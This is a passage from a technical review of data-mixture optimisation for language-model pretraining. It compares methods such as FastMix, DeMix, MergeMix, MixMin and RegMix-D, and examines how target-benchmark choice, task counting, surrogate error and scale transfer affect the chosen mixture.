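FastMix differs from DoGE mainly in taking the target's gradient after the step instead of before it. It also adds a small reward for spreading weight across domains and includes the training loss as a minor part of the target.

The main pretraining test used loss on Pile-CC as the target, as RegMix did. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 25 billion tokens of the chosen mixture averaged 48.2 on 14 benchmarks, compared with 47.5 for CLIMB and 47.2 for RegMix.

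It is doubtful that FastMix's leads of 0.7 points over CLIMB and 1.0 over RegMix both exceed run-to-run noise. The FastMix paper reports no repeated runs. The closest evidence comes from *REGMIX-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which tested a variant of RegMix that changes the mixture several times during training, with the same model size, dataset and token count. With three, five, seven and nine changes, one version of the variant averaged 48.0, 48.4, 48.0 and 48.4 on 13 tasks. That pattern has no obvious explanation, which suggests that differences of about 0.4 points mean little. These tests also used a single random seed, and a new seed could shift the scores further. FastMix's lead over CLIMB could therefore be largely noise. Its lead over RegMix is more likely to be real, but only repeated runs could confirm that.

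The saving in search compute is much clearer. FastMix's developers report 1.3 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), against 71.9 for CLIMB and 720.5 for RegMix. Zhao and colleagues put RegMix's swarm of 512 proxies at only about 256 GPU-hours, which would still be about 200 times FastMix's figure. A swarm can also take more GPU time than its operation count suggests. Zhao and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model took 174 GPU-hours to train, less than the swarm, although Liu and colleagues put the swarm's compute at 2% of a large run's. Presumably a tiny model leaves most of a modern GPU idle.

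FastMix reports several problems with industrial data. The method needs a target with a gradient, which accuracy lacks because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves every answer unchanged. Attempts to estimate a gradient for accuracy rarely converged, so the paper recommends using the loss on correct answers instead. This also failed at first, because benchmark-style answers are much shorter than pretraining documents and produce very different gradients. Joining several answers into one long sequence fixed the problem. A strict repetition cap worked better than the reward for spreading weight. The paper also advises caution with proxies under 500 million parameters, although the proxy in its own pretraining test had about 1 million.

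They did optimise directly for benchmarks when fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The search used only two mathematics tests, yet the resulting mixture also scored highest among the compared methods on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. This is encouraging evidence of transfer to other abilities, but fine-tuning adjusts an already pretrained model, so the result may not carry over to pretraining mixtures.

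### Model merging

Another approach is to train one specialist per domain, all from the same starting model, and then average their parameters. If the starting parameters are $\theta_0$ and specialist $k$ ends at $\theta_k$, the merged model for mixture $p$ is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}(p) = \theta_0 + \sum_k p_k (\theta_k - \theta_0).$$

The developer hopes that this model behaves like one trained on the mixture $p$. If it does, testing a mixture takes very little compute once the specialists exist, since it needs only a new average and a run through the benchmarks. In *Decouple Searching from Training* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method called DeMix, benchmarking a 1.7-billion-parameter model took 0.3 GPU-hours, while training it on 2 billion tokens took 46. Merging also lets the developer optimise accuracy directly, because it needs no gradient of the target.

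Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, explain why the imitation should work. Let $g_k$ be the gradient on domain $k$ at the start, and let $H_k$ be the matrix that describes how that gradient changes as the parameters move. After $T$ small steps of size $\eta$, the two models are approximately

$$\theta_{\text{mixed}} \approx \theta_0 - \eta T \sum_k p_k g_k + \frac{(\eta T)^2}{2} \sum_{k,j} p_k p_j H_k g_j,$$

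$$\theta_{\text{merged}} \approx \theta_0 - \eta T \sum_k p_k g_k + \frac{(\eta T)^2}{2} \sum_k p_k H_k g_k.$$

The first two terms match exactly. The last terms differ because, in real mixed training, a step on code changes what the model then learns from web text, whereas specialists train separately. In this approximation, the error grows with the square of the training length. The specialists must therefore start from the same point and stay close to it, so merging suits the later stages of pretraining but is a poor way to choose the mixture for the first stage.

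Wang and colleagues trained four specialists, for mathematics, code, instruction data and everything else, on only 5 billion tokens each. They started from a model with 8 billion parameters, about 1.4 billion active for any one token, that had already trained on 2 trillion tokens. They benchmarked 40 merged models and fitted boosted trees to the scores. To check the predictions, they trained the model on 12 mixtures in full. The predicted and actual rankings by overall score had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For individual abilities, the correlation ranged from 0.72 for language understanding to 0.98 for knowledge.

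After 200 billion more tokens, the model trained on the chosen mixture averaged 58.4, compared with 57.9 for a mixture that the company's data team had tuned by hand and 54.2 for the natural distribution. Training the specialists took 20 billion tokens, while tuning by hand had taken ten runs of 200 billion, so merging did about as well as the data team with about a hundredth of the training. The chosen mixture still used the team's hand-set shares within each of the four domains, and automating those too gave 58.2. The same benchmarks appear to have both guided the search and measured the result, so the scores are weak evidence of performance on other tests.

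In a larger check of rank agreement, Li and colleagues trained 96 models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 50 billion tokens of a different mixture. They compared the mixtures' true rankings, taken from these models, with the rankings from merged models and ordinary proxies. Merging seven specialists, each trained on 30 billion tokens, gave an average correlation of 0.81. A swarm of 112 proxies with a similar total token budget reached 0.53, and the proxy approach needed about six times as many tokens to reach 0.82. Among the best quarter of mixtures, the merged models' average correlation fell to 0.59, and their correlation on general benchmarks was zero. The swarm that used the most compute did no better on those benchmarks, at 0.03, probably because good mixtures barely differ on them.

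The 0.81 is the mean of separate correlations for general benchmarks (0.64), code (0.81) and mathematics (0.98). Merged models can therefore be used to identify which mixtures are good for mathematics and which are good for code. Choosing a mixture also requires weighing one ability against the other, and another of Li and colleagues' experiments suggests that merged models may be less reliable for this. They blended one mathematics dataset with one code dataset in four ratios and compared training on the actual mixture with merging. The table shows their scores after 30 billion tokens, with the averages added.

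| Code share | Mixed: maths | Mixed: code | Mixed: average | Merged: maths | Merged: code | Merged: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.8 | 30.9 | 21.3 | 8.1 | 30.1 | 19.1 |
| 60% | 15.1 | 31.5 | 23.3 | 11.2 | 23.1 | 17.1 |
| 40% | 18.3 | 29.5 | 23.9 | 15.3 | 19.6 | 17.5 |
| 20% | 20.0 | 25.1 | 22.6 | 20.0 | 15.4 | 17.7 |

A model trained on 20% code keeps most of the programming ability of one trained on 80%, because the first portion of code improves that ability the most. The corresponding merged model moves only a fifth of the way toward the code specialist and loses half of that ability. Choosing the merged model with the highest average score would mean using 80% code, which was the worst of the four ratios when Li and colleagues trained on it. After 2 billion tokens, the ratios ranked in the same order under merging as under direct training, as the theory predicts. The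 full DeMix search uses seven datasets and average ranks instead of average scores, so the error may be smaller there, but briefly trained specialists like those in MergeMix look safer.

The mixtures that DeMix found were still competitive. With 224 merged models, the search led to a 1.7-billion-parameter model that scored 58.8 on general benchmarks, 22.5 on code and 15.8 on mathematics. CLIMB, with about twice the training budget, reached 58.7, 21.1 and 16.1. However, the search was unstable. With the same specialists, the mathematics score was 19.3 using 56 merged models and 12.0 using 448.

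### Averaging predictions and choosing experiments

Thudi, Rovers and colleagues (2025), in *MixMin*, also train one model per source, but average the models' predictions instead of their parameters. Let $f_j(y)$ be the probability that the model for source $j$ gives to a piece of target text $y$, and let $D$ be a sample of such texts. MixMin chooses the shares that make the sample most probable under the averaged predictions:

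$$\min_{p \in \Delta} \; -\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{y \in D} \log \sum_j p_j f_j(y).$$

This problem is convex, so it has no false minima and following the slope downhill leads to the best answer. The justification is that a perfect model of mixed text would predict the weighted average of the predictions of perfect models of each source. Real models are far from perfect, but ones that took little compute to train worked well enough in practice. Finding a mixture took about 0.15% of the compute needed to train a 410-million-parameter model, and the mixtures lowered the negative log-likelihood of four targets by 1 to 5%. Three of the targets were multiple-choice science or common-sense tests. For these, Thudi and colleagues optimised the probability of the question and answer together, so a mixture could do well partly by making the model better at predicting the wording of exam questions.

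Bayesian optimisation keeps the ordinary proxies but aims to train fewer of them. *ADMIRE-BayesOpt* (Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) uses a Gaussian process as the surrogate, which gives each untried mixture a predicted score and a margin of uncertainty. If the best score so far is $y^*$, the next proxy trains on the mixture with the largest expected improvement, $\mathbb{E}[\max(0, y - y^*)]$. The expected improvement can be large because the predicted score is high or because the prediction is very uncertain. A second version also chooses the size of the next proxy, based on the information expected from a run per unit of compute.

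This version found the best fine-tuning mixture for models of up to 7 billion parameters more than five times as fast as RegMix. But the RegMix baseline used a linear surrogate, which Liu and colleagues had found less accurate than boosted trees. The team also released results from 460 fine-tuning runs, which took 13,119 GPU-hours. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the mixture that scored best on the development benchmarks was no longer among the best when the average included unseen benchmarks. The mixture with the best overall average scored near the bottom on HumanEval, a programming test.

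### Mixtures that change during training

A fixed mixture may be a compromise if a model needs different data early and late in training. RegMix-D addresses this by fitting its surrogate to each proxy's whole loss curve instead of just the endpoint. The surrogate takes the current step, mixture and loss, and predicts the loss at the next checkpoint. At each of five points in the run, the developer switches to the mixture with the best predicted loss. In one such schedule, the share of web text fell as low as 56% early on, compared with a constant 87% under RegMix. The 1-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4 on the 13 tasks, compared with 47.4 for RegMix. All 26 settings that Zhao and colleagues tried beat RegMix, but they compared every one with the same single RegMix run. If that run scored low by chance, all 26 gains would be overstated.

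In Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TiKMiX*, the signal comes from the large model itself. At intervals during training, the method estimates each domain's influence on each validation task:

$$I_j = -\nabla \ell_{\text{target}}(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_j(\theta).$$

This is DoGE's inner product with a correction, $H^{-1}$, for the curvature of the training loss. A negative value means extra weight on domain $j$ should lower the target loss. The simpler version of the method looks for shares with a large total benefit, spread evenly over tasks and domains, and rejects any mixture that would help some task less than the current mixture does. Measuring influence took only 0.1 billion tokens and no extra training. Across ten mixtures, each used to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, total influence correlated with average benchmark scores at 0.79.

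Not every model benefits from changing the mixture during training. MergeMix repeated its search halfway through the 200-billion-token stage, found almost the same mixture as before, and gained nothing by switching. The model had already finished general pretraining, so its best mixture may have changed less than it would for a model starting from scratch.

The table compares the methods as their developers tested them. The costs are in different units because the papers report them differently.

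| Method | What is trained | What is optimised | Cost of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoGE | One 82-million-parameter proxy | Corpus loss | 10,000 training steps |
| FastMix | One proxy of about 1 million parameters | Corpus loss | 1.3 GPU-hours |
| MergeMix | Four 8-billion-parameter specialists | Task accuracy | 20 billion training tokens, plus benchmarking |
| DeMix | Seven 1.7-billion-parameter specialists | Task accuracy, as average rank | About 210 billion training tokens, plus benchmarking |
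| MixMin | One small model per source | Task loss on questions and answers, or corpus loss | 0.15% of a 410-million-parameter run |
| ADMIRE | Proxies of one or several sizes, one after another | Corpus loss in pretraining, task accuracy in fine-tuning | Set by the developer's budget |
| RegMix-D | 128 or 512 proxies of 1 million parameters | Corpus loss | About 64 or 256 GPU-hours |
| TiKMiX, simpler version | No extra model | Task loss | About a fifth of RegMix's compute |

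## How does the choice of target tasks change the mixture?

In the two-domain example, more code helps a programming task and hurts a common-sense task. The surrogates predict both scores for any share of code, but the developer still has to decide how much each score matters. Let the code task have weight $w$ and the common-sense task weight $1-w$. The developer then minimises

$$w\,\exp(-0.2 - 2.0x) + (1-w)\,\exp(-1.5 + 1.2x).$$

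Setting the slope to zero gives the best code share,

$$x = \frac{1.81 + \ln\big(w/(1-w)\big)}{3.2},$$

or the nearest limit if the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1.

| Weight on the code task | Best code share | Code task | Common-sense task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | Nearly 100% | 0.11 | 0.74 |

The last two columns show the part of the BPB that depends on the mixture, where lower is better. Every row uses the same data, proxies and surrogates. Changing the weight alone takes the mixture from mostly web text to almost pure code. Below a weight of about 0.14, the best mixture has no code.

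Most developers set $w$ indirectly, by choosing a list of tasks and taking the plain average. Adding a second programming task that behaves just like the first raises $w$ from one half to two thirds and the best code share from 57% to 78%.

Equally weighted tasks still influence the mixture unequally. Starting from no code, adding a little code lowers the code task's BPB about six times as fast as it raises the common-sense task's. In a real suite, the tasks whose BPB changes most with the mixture influence it most, regardless of how important the developer thinks they are.

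A repetition cap can hide these differences. If code can make up at most 20% of the mixture, as in the earlier version of the example, every weight above about 0.24 gives the same 20% share of code. Two developers with quite different aims could then train on the same data.

### The same web pages, aimed at two benchmarks

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) changed the target while keeping the data and the proxies fixed. They sorted a web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics, which Olmix and Olmo 3 later used, and also into 24 formats, such as tutorials, news articles and product pages. Following RegMix's procedure, they trained 512 proxies with 50 million parameters each on different topic mixtures and another 512 on different format mixtures.

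The targets were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of school, university and professional subjects, and HellaSwag, the common-sense sentence-completion test. Wettig and colleagues looked for the mixture with the lowest BPB on each benchmark and on the average of the two, allowing no domain more than 6.5 times its natural share. The table gives some of the topic shares they found as percentages of training tokens.

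| Topic | Natural share | For MMLU | For HellaSwag | For both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4 | 26 | 2 | 26 |
| Health | 7 | 14 | 5 | 7 |
| History | 2 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Software development | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Home and hobbies | 6 | 1 | 17 | 11 |
| Sports and fitness | 7 | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| Fashion and beauty | 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The MMLU mixture has more than ten times as much science as the HellaSwag mixture. Science in the MMLU mixture is at 6.4 times its natural share, so the limit of 6.5 may have kept it from going higher. The mixtures also differ in format. Academic writing rises from 3% to 17% for MMLU and falls to 2% for HellaSwag. Tutorials rise from 4% to 20% for HellaSwag but only to 5% for MMLU. The tutorial category includes pages from WikiHow, one of HellaSwag's sources, which may partly explain the larger rise for HellaSwag.

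Baniecki and colleagues' HellaSwag mixture only partly matches Wettig and colleagues'. Both searches favoured adult content and home and hobbies, but Baniecki and colleagues' search gave health and food the maximum shares allowed, while Wettig and colleagues' slightly lowered them. The searches used different web data, proxies and surrogates, so I would trust the topics on which they agree more than the exact shares.

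The mixture for both benchmarks keeps nearly all the science of the MMLU mixture and about two thirds of the home and hobbies of the HellaSwag mixture, so it isn't halfway between them. Fashion and beauty falls to half its natural share, though the HellaSwag mixture doubles it. Software development also falls to 1%, lower than for either benchmark alone. This could happen because topics that help one benchmark a lot displace those that help a little. It could also be noise, since Wettig and colleagues warn that their predicted mixtures rest on relatively few small training runs.

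They then trained models with 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens of each mixture and tested them on nine benchmarks of knowledge, science and common sense. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Mixture | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | PIQA | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural distribution | 30.3 | 57.5 | 62.2 | 71.3 | 51.6 |
| Topics for MMLU | 32.3 | 52.7 | 70.2 | 68.5 | 52.1 |
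| Topics for HellaSwag | 30.1 | 60.1 | 63.3 | 72.8 | 51.2 |
| Topics for both | 31.4 | 56.2 | 70.3 | 72.1 | 53.7 |
| Formats for both | 31.7 | 60.9 | 65.8 | 74.1 | 53.4 |
| Topics and formats for both | 32.7 | 60.1 | 69.7 | 73.4 | 54.6 |

Choosing topics for MMLU raised the MMLU score by 2.0 points and lowered the HellaSwag score by 4.8. The largest gain was 8.0 points on ARC-Easy, a school science test that was not a target. The model seems to have specialised, getting better at science questions generally and worse at everyday situations. The gain on MMLU is harder to interpret, because all these models score only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Choosing topics for HellaSwag improved the score on PIQA, the test of everyday physical reasoning, but lowered the score on OpenBookQA, an elementary science test, by 4.6 points. The nine-test average ended slightly below that of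 the natural distribution.

Choosing topics for both benchmarks left HellaSwag 1.3 points below the natural distribution, even though it made up half of the target. BPB on MMLU may have been more sensitive to topic than BPB on HellaSwag, as the code task is in the two-domain example. Choosing formats for both benchmarks raised both scores, and even the formats chosen for HellaSwag alone raised MMLU by 0.8 points. How much two targets conflict therefore depends partly on how the developer divides the data. A developer who relies on automatic clustering might miss the option of changing formats, because the clusters Wettig and colleagues tried mostly followed topics.

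Quality filters change the mixture in similar ways without targeting a specific benchmark. FineWeb-Edu is a widely used filter that keeps web pages a model has rated as educational. The pages it kept were 16% science and technology, 14% health, 9% history and 0.3% fashion and beauty, much like the MMLU mixture. Training on the filtered data raised the MMLU score to 34.3% and lowered the HellaSwag score to 56.0%.

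To test how much of the FineWeb-Edu filter's gain came from its mixture, Wettig and colleagues trained on random pages in the same topic and format proportions as the pages the filter selects. This gave 73% of the filter's gain on MMLU and 84% of its gain on the nine-test average. Matching the proportions of the filter used in the DCLM dataset gave only 35% of its average gain, so that gain depends more on which pages the filter picks within each domain. When they applied FineWeb-Edu within the mixture chosen for both MMLU and HellaSwag, HellaSwag rose to 62.5% and MMLU stayed at 34.2%.

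### Mixtures for separate subjects

The main CLIMB search targeted general reasoning. Diao and colleagues ran separate searches for the best mixture for each of three groups of MMLU subjects: science and engineering, the humanities, and the social sciences. They used 21 clusters, 16 from the web and five from existing collections.

The mixture for science and engineering drew 61% of its weight from a cluster of mostly biology, genetics, astronomy and climate science, and 36% from a cluster of mostly physics and materials. The mixture for general reasoning was more spread out. Its four main clusters were the biology and astronomy cluster (13%), an earth and space science cluster (18%), FineWeb-Edu pages, and Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic educational text. Searches using proxy models with 62 million and 350 million parameters produced the same four main clusters, but with different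 weights.

The humanities mixture relied on FineWeb-Edu, a cluster of biography, history and policy, and the physics cluster. Why physics would help with humanities questions is unclear. The cluster labels may be misleading, since they come from a language model's summary of only 100 documents per cluster, or the search may have picked up noise. Similarity to the test questions didn't reliably predict the weights for science and engineering either, where the biology cluster received more weight than the physics cluster even though physics was the closest match.

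These mixtures, like the main one, were for a short final stage of training, which partly explains why they are so lopsided. Diao and colleagues also deliberately sampled mixtures that gave most clusters little or no weight. The clearest improvement was in the social sciences, where a 1-billion-parameter model scored 41.8%, compared with 36.7% for equal shares of every cluster. A 350-million-parameter model scored 28.7% in science and engineering and 29.6% in the humanities, but guessing would give about 25%, so those scores are too low to show that the mixtures produced much knowledge of either field.

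### Text as a target

Many methods, including RegMix, minimise the loss on a body of text instead of the error on a benchmark. Someone still has to choose that text, even though it looks like a more neutral target than a benchmark.

In *Domain2Vec*, Zhang, Tissue and colleagues (2025) found that the ranking of data mixtures depended much more on the text used to evaluate them than on model size. They blended C4, a cleaned web crawl, with Knowledge Pile, a collection that helps models with knowledge and mathematics, in six ratios from all of one to all of the other. They trained models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters on each blend, then measured the loss on 20 kinds of text, including European Parliament proceedings and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The ranking of the blends differed considerably from one kind of text to another, but for any one text it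 was almost the same at both model sizes, with a correlation of 0.97.

Their method, Domain2Vec, makes the target an explicit input. A classifier sorts sample documents from a dataset into 260 categories, most of them clusters of English or Chinese text, and the average result becomes a vector $v$ describing the dataset. If the columns of a matrix $V$ are the vectors of the training domains, then $Vp$ describes the mixture $p$. The simplest version of the method solves

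$$\min_{p \in \Delta} \; \mathrm{Dist}(Vp,\, v_{\text{target}}),$$

where $\mathrm{Dist}$ measures how far apart two vectors are. It needs no proxies, and replacing $v_{\text{target}}$ gives a new mixture immediately. On the 20 texts, its predicted rankings of the six blends had a correlation of 0.67 with the true ones. That is useful for a method with no training runs, but far from exact.

For their benchmark tests, Zhang and colleagues followed RegMix in targeting loss on Pile-CC, the web text on which loss had tracked benchmark scores best. They then trained models of 106 million to 1 billion parameters on several mixtures and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks.

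| Mixture | Average score |
|---|---|
| The Pile's hand-set weights | 42.4% |
| Domain2Vec, matching vectors | 43.2% |
| Domain2Vec, with RegMix's surrogate | 43.6% |
| Pile-CC only | 43.9% |
| DoReMi | 43.9% |
| RegMix | 44.1% |

The first four rows support the link between that loss and benchmark scores. The two Domain2Vec mixtures lowered the loss on Pile-CC by about 4.0% and 4.6% relative to the hand-set weights, and the one with the lower loss had the higher benchmark average. Training only on Pile-CC did better still. But the benchmarks mainly test common sense, reading and science, and none test programming. Web text is a much more natural guide to these skills than to code. Even within this set, training only on Pile-CC gave the lowest of the six scores on SciQ, a science test, while the hand-set weights gave the highest.

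Wettig and colleagues' results show a clearer limit to using loss to choose data. They measured how well their models predicted held-out pages from the unfiltered web corpus. The natural distribution had the best perplexity, 12.1, but averaged only 51.6% on the benchmarks. The topic and format mixture for both benchmarks had a worse perplexity, 12.6, but a better average, 54.6%. FineWeb-Edu had a much worse perplexity, 14.7, and still averaged 54.2%. Loss on web text seems useful for deciding how much web text to mix with court opinions and patents, but it is a poor guide to which web pages to use, because favouring certain pages makes the data less like the web as a whole.

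In response to the charge that they overfit to a chosen text, Zhang and colleagues say that every method needs some dataset as a guide, that their simplest method trains no model and so cannot overfit, and that they tested on 12 benchmarks. The first point is right, but it means that the guide is a target. The second does not follow, since a mixture can match one text too closely even if no model was trained to find it. Testing on 12 benchmarks is a better answer, but most of them are similar in kind to those Liu and colleagues used when they picked Pile-CC.

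### How Olmo 3's suite was built

A broad list of tests should make the mixture depend less on any one of them. Ettinger and colleagues built such a list for Olmo 3, starting from the abilities they wanted to cover, mainly science, medical knowledge, mathematics and code.

Ettinger and colleagues first needed to know which tests measured similar things. They collected about 23,000 scores from 70 models made by other developers and treated two tests as similar if the models ranked in a similar order on both. They then grouped the tests using Ward's method, a standard clustering technique that repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the variation within groups, and chose by hand where to stop. They also moved some tests so that each group had a single format, and split the multiple-choice tests into science and everything else. This produced six groups: science multiple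 choice, other multiple choice, answers in the model's own words, mathematics, code, and filling gaps in code.

I see one weakness in using rankings this way, which is that the 70 models differ greatly in size and training, and a much stronger model tends to beat a weaker one on most tests. Two tests could therefore rank the models alike even if a change in the data moved their scores in opposite directions. Comparing how test scores change across a swarm would be more relevant for choosing a mixture.

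The second step was to find measures that work on small models. Most of the tests have a correct answer or a human-written solution, so Ettinger and colleagues used these reference answers to make a BPB version of the suite for small experiments. They checked the measures on 25 small models and on the 70 external ones to see at what scale each was informative. The BPB version excludes tests without a reference answer, so those tests cannot influence a mixture chosen with it.

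They also removed or set aside tests that were too noisy. To measure noise, they compared the variation over the last 50 saved versions of a 13-billion-parameter model with the differences between ten models trained with similar compute. They dropped BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, because models tended to swing between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no. Wettig and colleagues also left it out, after a model trained on one of their better datasets scored more than nine points lower on it than a model trained on the natural distribution. Ettinger and colleagues kept CruxEval, which tests whether a model can work out a program's output or input, because they considered it relevant and unlike the other tests, but they left it out of the average as too noisy. Excluding noisy tests is sensible, but a test outside the average has no weight, so losing the ability it measures doesn't count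 against a mixture.

The final suite had 43 tasks, more than four times as many as the previous Olmo model's suite. The mixture search on web topics sharply raised the share of science and software development. In 1-billion-parameter models, the resulting mixture improved BPB by 0.056 on average and by 0.209 on the task that gained most. Thirteen of the 54 tasks in that comparison got worse, none by more than 0.035. Ettinger and colleagues also tried suites that emphasised question answering, mathematics or code, and each time the new mixture favoured the chosen ability.

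### One benchmark or seventeen?

Researchers also have to choose what to count as a task, as the figures of 43 and 54 suggest. In the Olmix experiments, Chen and colleagues counted each of the seven subjects in the MATH benchmark as a task, and did the same for each of the 17 programming languages in a translated version of the MBPP exercises. But they averaged MMLU's 58 listed subjects into four groups and counted each group as a task.

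The table shows the resulting weights and three alternatives. The listed tasks add up to 51, not the 52 that Chen and colleagues report, so the percentages may be very slightly off. The last column excludes mathematics and is based on the assumption that every code task behaves like the one in the two-domain example and every question-answering task like that example's common-sense task.

| What counts as one task | Mathematics | Code | Question answering | Best code share in the example |
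|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each subtask, with MMLU as four (Olmix) | 14% | 37% | 49% | 48% |
| Each subtask, with MMLU as 58 | 7% | 18% | 75% | 12% |
| Each benchmark | 5% | 15% | 80% | 4% |
| Each of the three families | 33% | 33% | 33% | 57% |

The tests are the same in every row, yet the best code share ranges from 4% to 57%. The 17 versions of MBPP make up a third of Olmix's task list. If each MMLU subject had also counted separately, MMLU would have made up more than half. Real suites are less tidy than the example in the table, and penalties and caps would narrow the range, but how the tests are counted can clearly change the mixture a great deal.

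The same kind of count may have affected Olmo 3's mixture of programming languages. The search for that mixture favoured Python over Java and Markdown, although the code collection contained more Java and more Markdown than Python. In the Olmix list, three of the 19 code tasks use Python, one uses Java and none uses Markdown. This list would favour Python whether or not it is better training data for other reasons.

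Averaging scores within groups of tasks and then across the groups would stop a benchmark from counting more just because it has many parts. Ettinger and colleagues group scores this way when they report results, but their mixture search minimises the average over individual tasks. Li and colleagues' DeMix averages ranks instead of scores, which prevents a task from gaining influence just because its scores vary widely. A developer can also predict performance on each group of abilities separately, as in the Laguna report, and then decide how to weight the groups.

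The Olmix study doesn't settle which weighting is best. Its trial of one surrogate per family didn't test equal family weights, because each family kept a weight proportional to its number of tasks. The study's metric, the average over all tasks, would also put a mixture optimised for equal family weights at a disadvantage, even if a developer would prefer the resulting model.

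## Why might the best-scoring mixture not give the most capable model?

Once a developer has chosen the target tasks and their weights, the search returns the mixture with the best predicted average score. That mixture may still not produce the most capable model. The predicted score may be too high, the mixture may suit a small model trained briefly better than a large one trained for longer, or the large model may score higher on the target tasks without gaining much of the ability they are supposed to measure.

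### From the predicted score to the real one

Every surrogate makes errors, and a search for the best prediction tends to find mixtures whose errors are favourable. Suppose that 100 mixtures all have a true BPB of 0.80, and that the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. The lowest of the 100 predictions will be, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations below the true value, or 0.775. A developer who chooses that mixture will expect it to improve BPB by 0.025, although it is no better than the others.

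Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula that shows how it grows with the number of candidates $n$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{largest of } n \text{ standard normal draws}] \approx \big(0.2069 \ln(\ln n) + 0.942\big)^4.$$

The largest of 100 independent, normally distributed errors averages 2.5 standard deviations, rising to 3.9 for 10,000 errors and 4.9 for a million. A surrogate model can easily score a million mixtures, but its errors are not independent, because every prediction uses the same few fitted coefficients. With a linear surrogate for 24 domains, the error for any mixture is a weighted average of the 24 coefficient errors, so it can't exceed the largest of these. If the coefficient errors are independent and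 have similar standard deviations, the largest averages about two standard deviations, however many mixtures the developer scores.

The search is still worthwhile if the mixtures really differ. Suppose the true BPBs also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The lowest of 100 predictions then averages about 0.765, and the mixture with that prediction has a true BPB of about 0.782. Half of the predicted improvement is real, because errors and real differences contribute equally to the spread of the predictions. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends a Bayesian remedy, which uses each estimate to update a prior belief about the options and so pulls the estimates toward the prior. If all the estimates are equally unreliable, the remedy shrinks the improvement the developer expects but doesn't change which mixture looks best.

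A surrogate's errors usually vary in size, though. *WingBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that search for better wing designs, describes its surrogate as least accurate far from the designs used to fit it, which is where optimisation leads. The same should be true of data mixtures. A swarm centred on the natural distribution contains few proxies trained with half their tokens from a small domain, so any prediction for such a mixture is mostly extrapolation.

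Developers usually check a surrogate on mixtures they left out of the fitting, but these come from the same distribution as the rest of the swarm. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that such checks can fail. In its example, the data come from random assignment, the model is accurate and calibrated, and analysts evaluate their choice on separate data, yet none of the predicted benefit is real. The optimised choice lies where data are sparse, so errors there barely affect the model's average accuracy. The example is artificial, but the paper argues that ordinary linear regression with many variables can fail in a similar way.

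The Olmix study provides the most direct evidence from data mixing. Chen and colleagues used an exact solver to find the mixture with the lowest predicted average BPB, then repeated the search with KL penalties of 0.01 and 0.05 for moving away from the natural distribution. Predicted BPB necessarily got worse as the penalty increased, but the 0.05 penalty produced the best of the 1-billion-parameter models trained on these mixtures. That was the strongest penalty they tried, so an even stronger one might work better. A less thorough search, which scored random mixtures and kept the best, did poorly, so it doesn't have the same benefit as a penalty.

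This result doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer's curse, because the predictions were for 30-million-parameter proxies and the measured scores came from models about 30 times larger. Chen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to both surrogate error and the change of scale. A developer could separate the two by training a few more proxies on the chosen mixture. If they scored below the prediction, the cause would be surrogate error. If they matched it and the large model still scored lower, the cause would be the change of scale.

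### From a small run to a large one

Chen and colleagues tested how well small models predict large ones by training proxies and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and ranking both by average BPB. The rank correlation was about 0.73 for proxies with 1 million parameters and 0.90 for proxies with 30 million. Proxies with 15 million did almost as well as those with 30 million. These results seem to contradict RegMix's recommendation of 1-million-parameter proxies, unless those proxies really had about 15 million parameters.

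If scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.90 means that two random mixtures rank in the same order on small and large models about 86% of the time, compared with about 77% at a correlation of 0.73. But a developer mostly needs to choose among good mixtures, which have similar scores, so the same amount of noise changes their order more often. Under the same assumption, a correlation of 0.90 across all mixtures falls to about 0.7 within the best quarter. There was a similar drop in the DeMix experiments, from 0.81 to 0.59.

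A better surrogate can't correct for this. In the Olmix study, separate surrogates for each family of tasks predicted the performance of unseen proxies better than a single surrogate for the overall average (correlations of 0.958 and 0.866). But the 1-billion-parameter models trained on the resulting mixtures did about equally well. Chen and colleagues attribute this to noise in the step from proxy to large model, because the better surrogate did lead to a better mixture at 30 million parameters.

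*Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts RegMix, in which the rankings of mixtures stayed stable across the scales tested, with AutoScale, which models how the best mixture changes with the number of training tokens. According to the survey, neither method is guaranteed to transfer beyond the models and data its developers sampled. Transfer may fail because scarce data repeat more often in a long run, or because a larger model may benefit from a different balance of subjects even when nothing repeats.

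### Why scarce data repeat more in a long run

Suppose a domain has $D_{\text{target}}$ unique tokens and takes a share $h$ of a run of $D_{\text{total}}$ tokens. The number of passes through that domain is

$$r = \frac{h\, D_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{target}}}.$$

If a dataset's share of the mixture stays fixed, a full run 16 times as long as the proxy run makes 16 times as many passes over that dataset, so the proxy's results may not apply to the full run.

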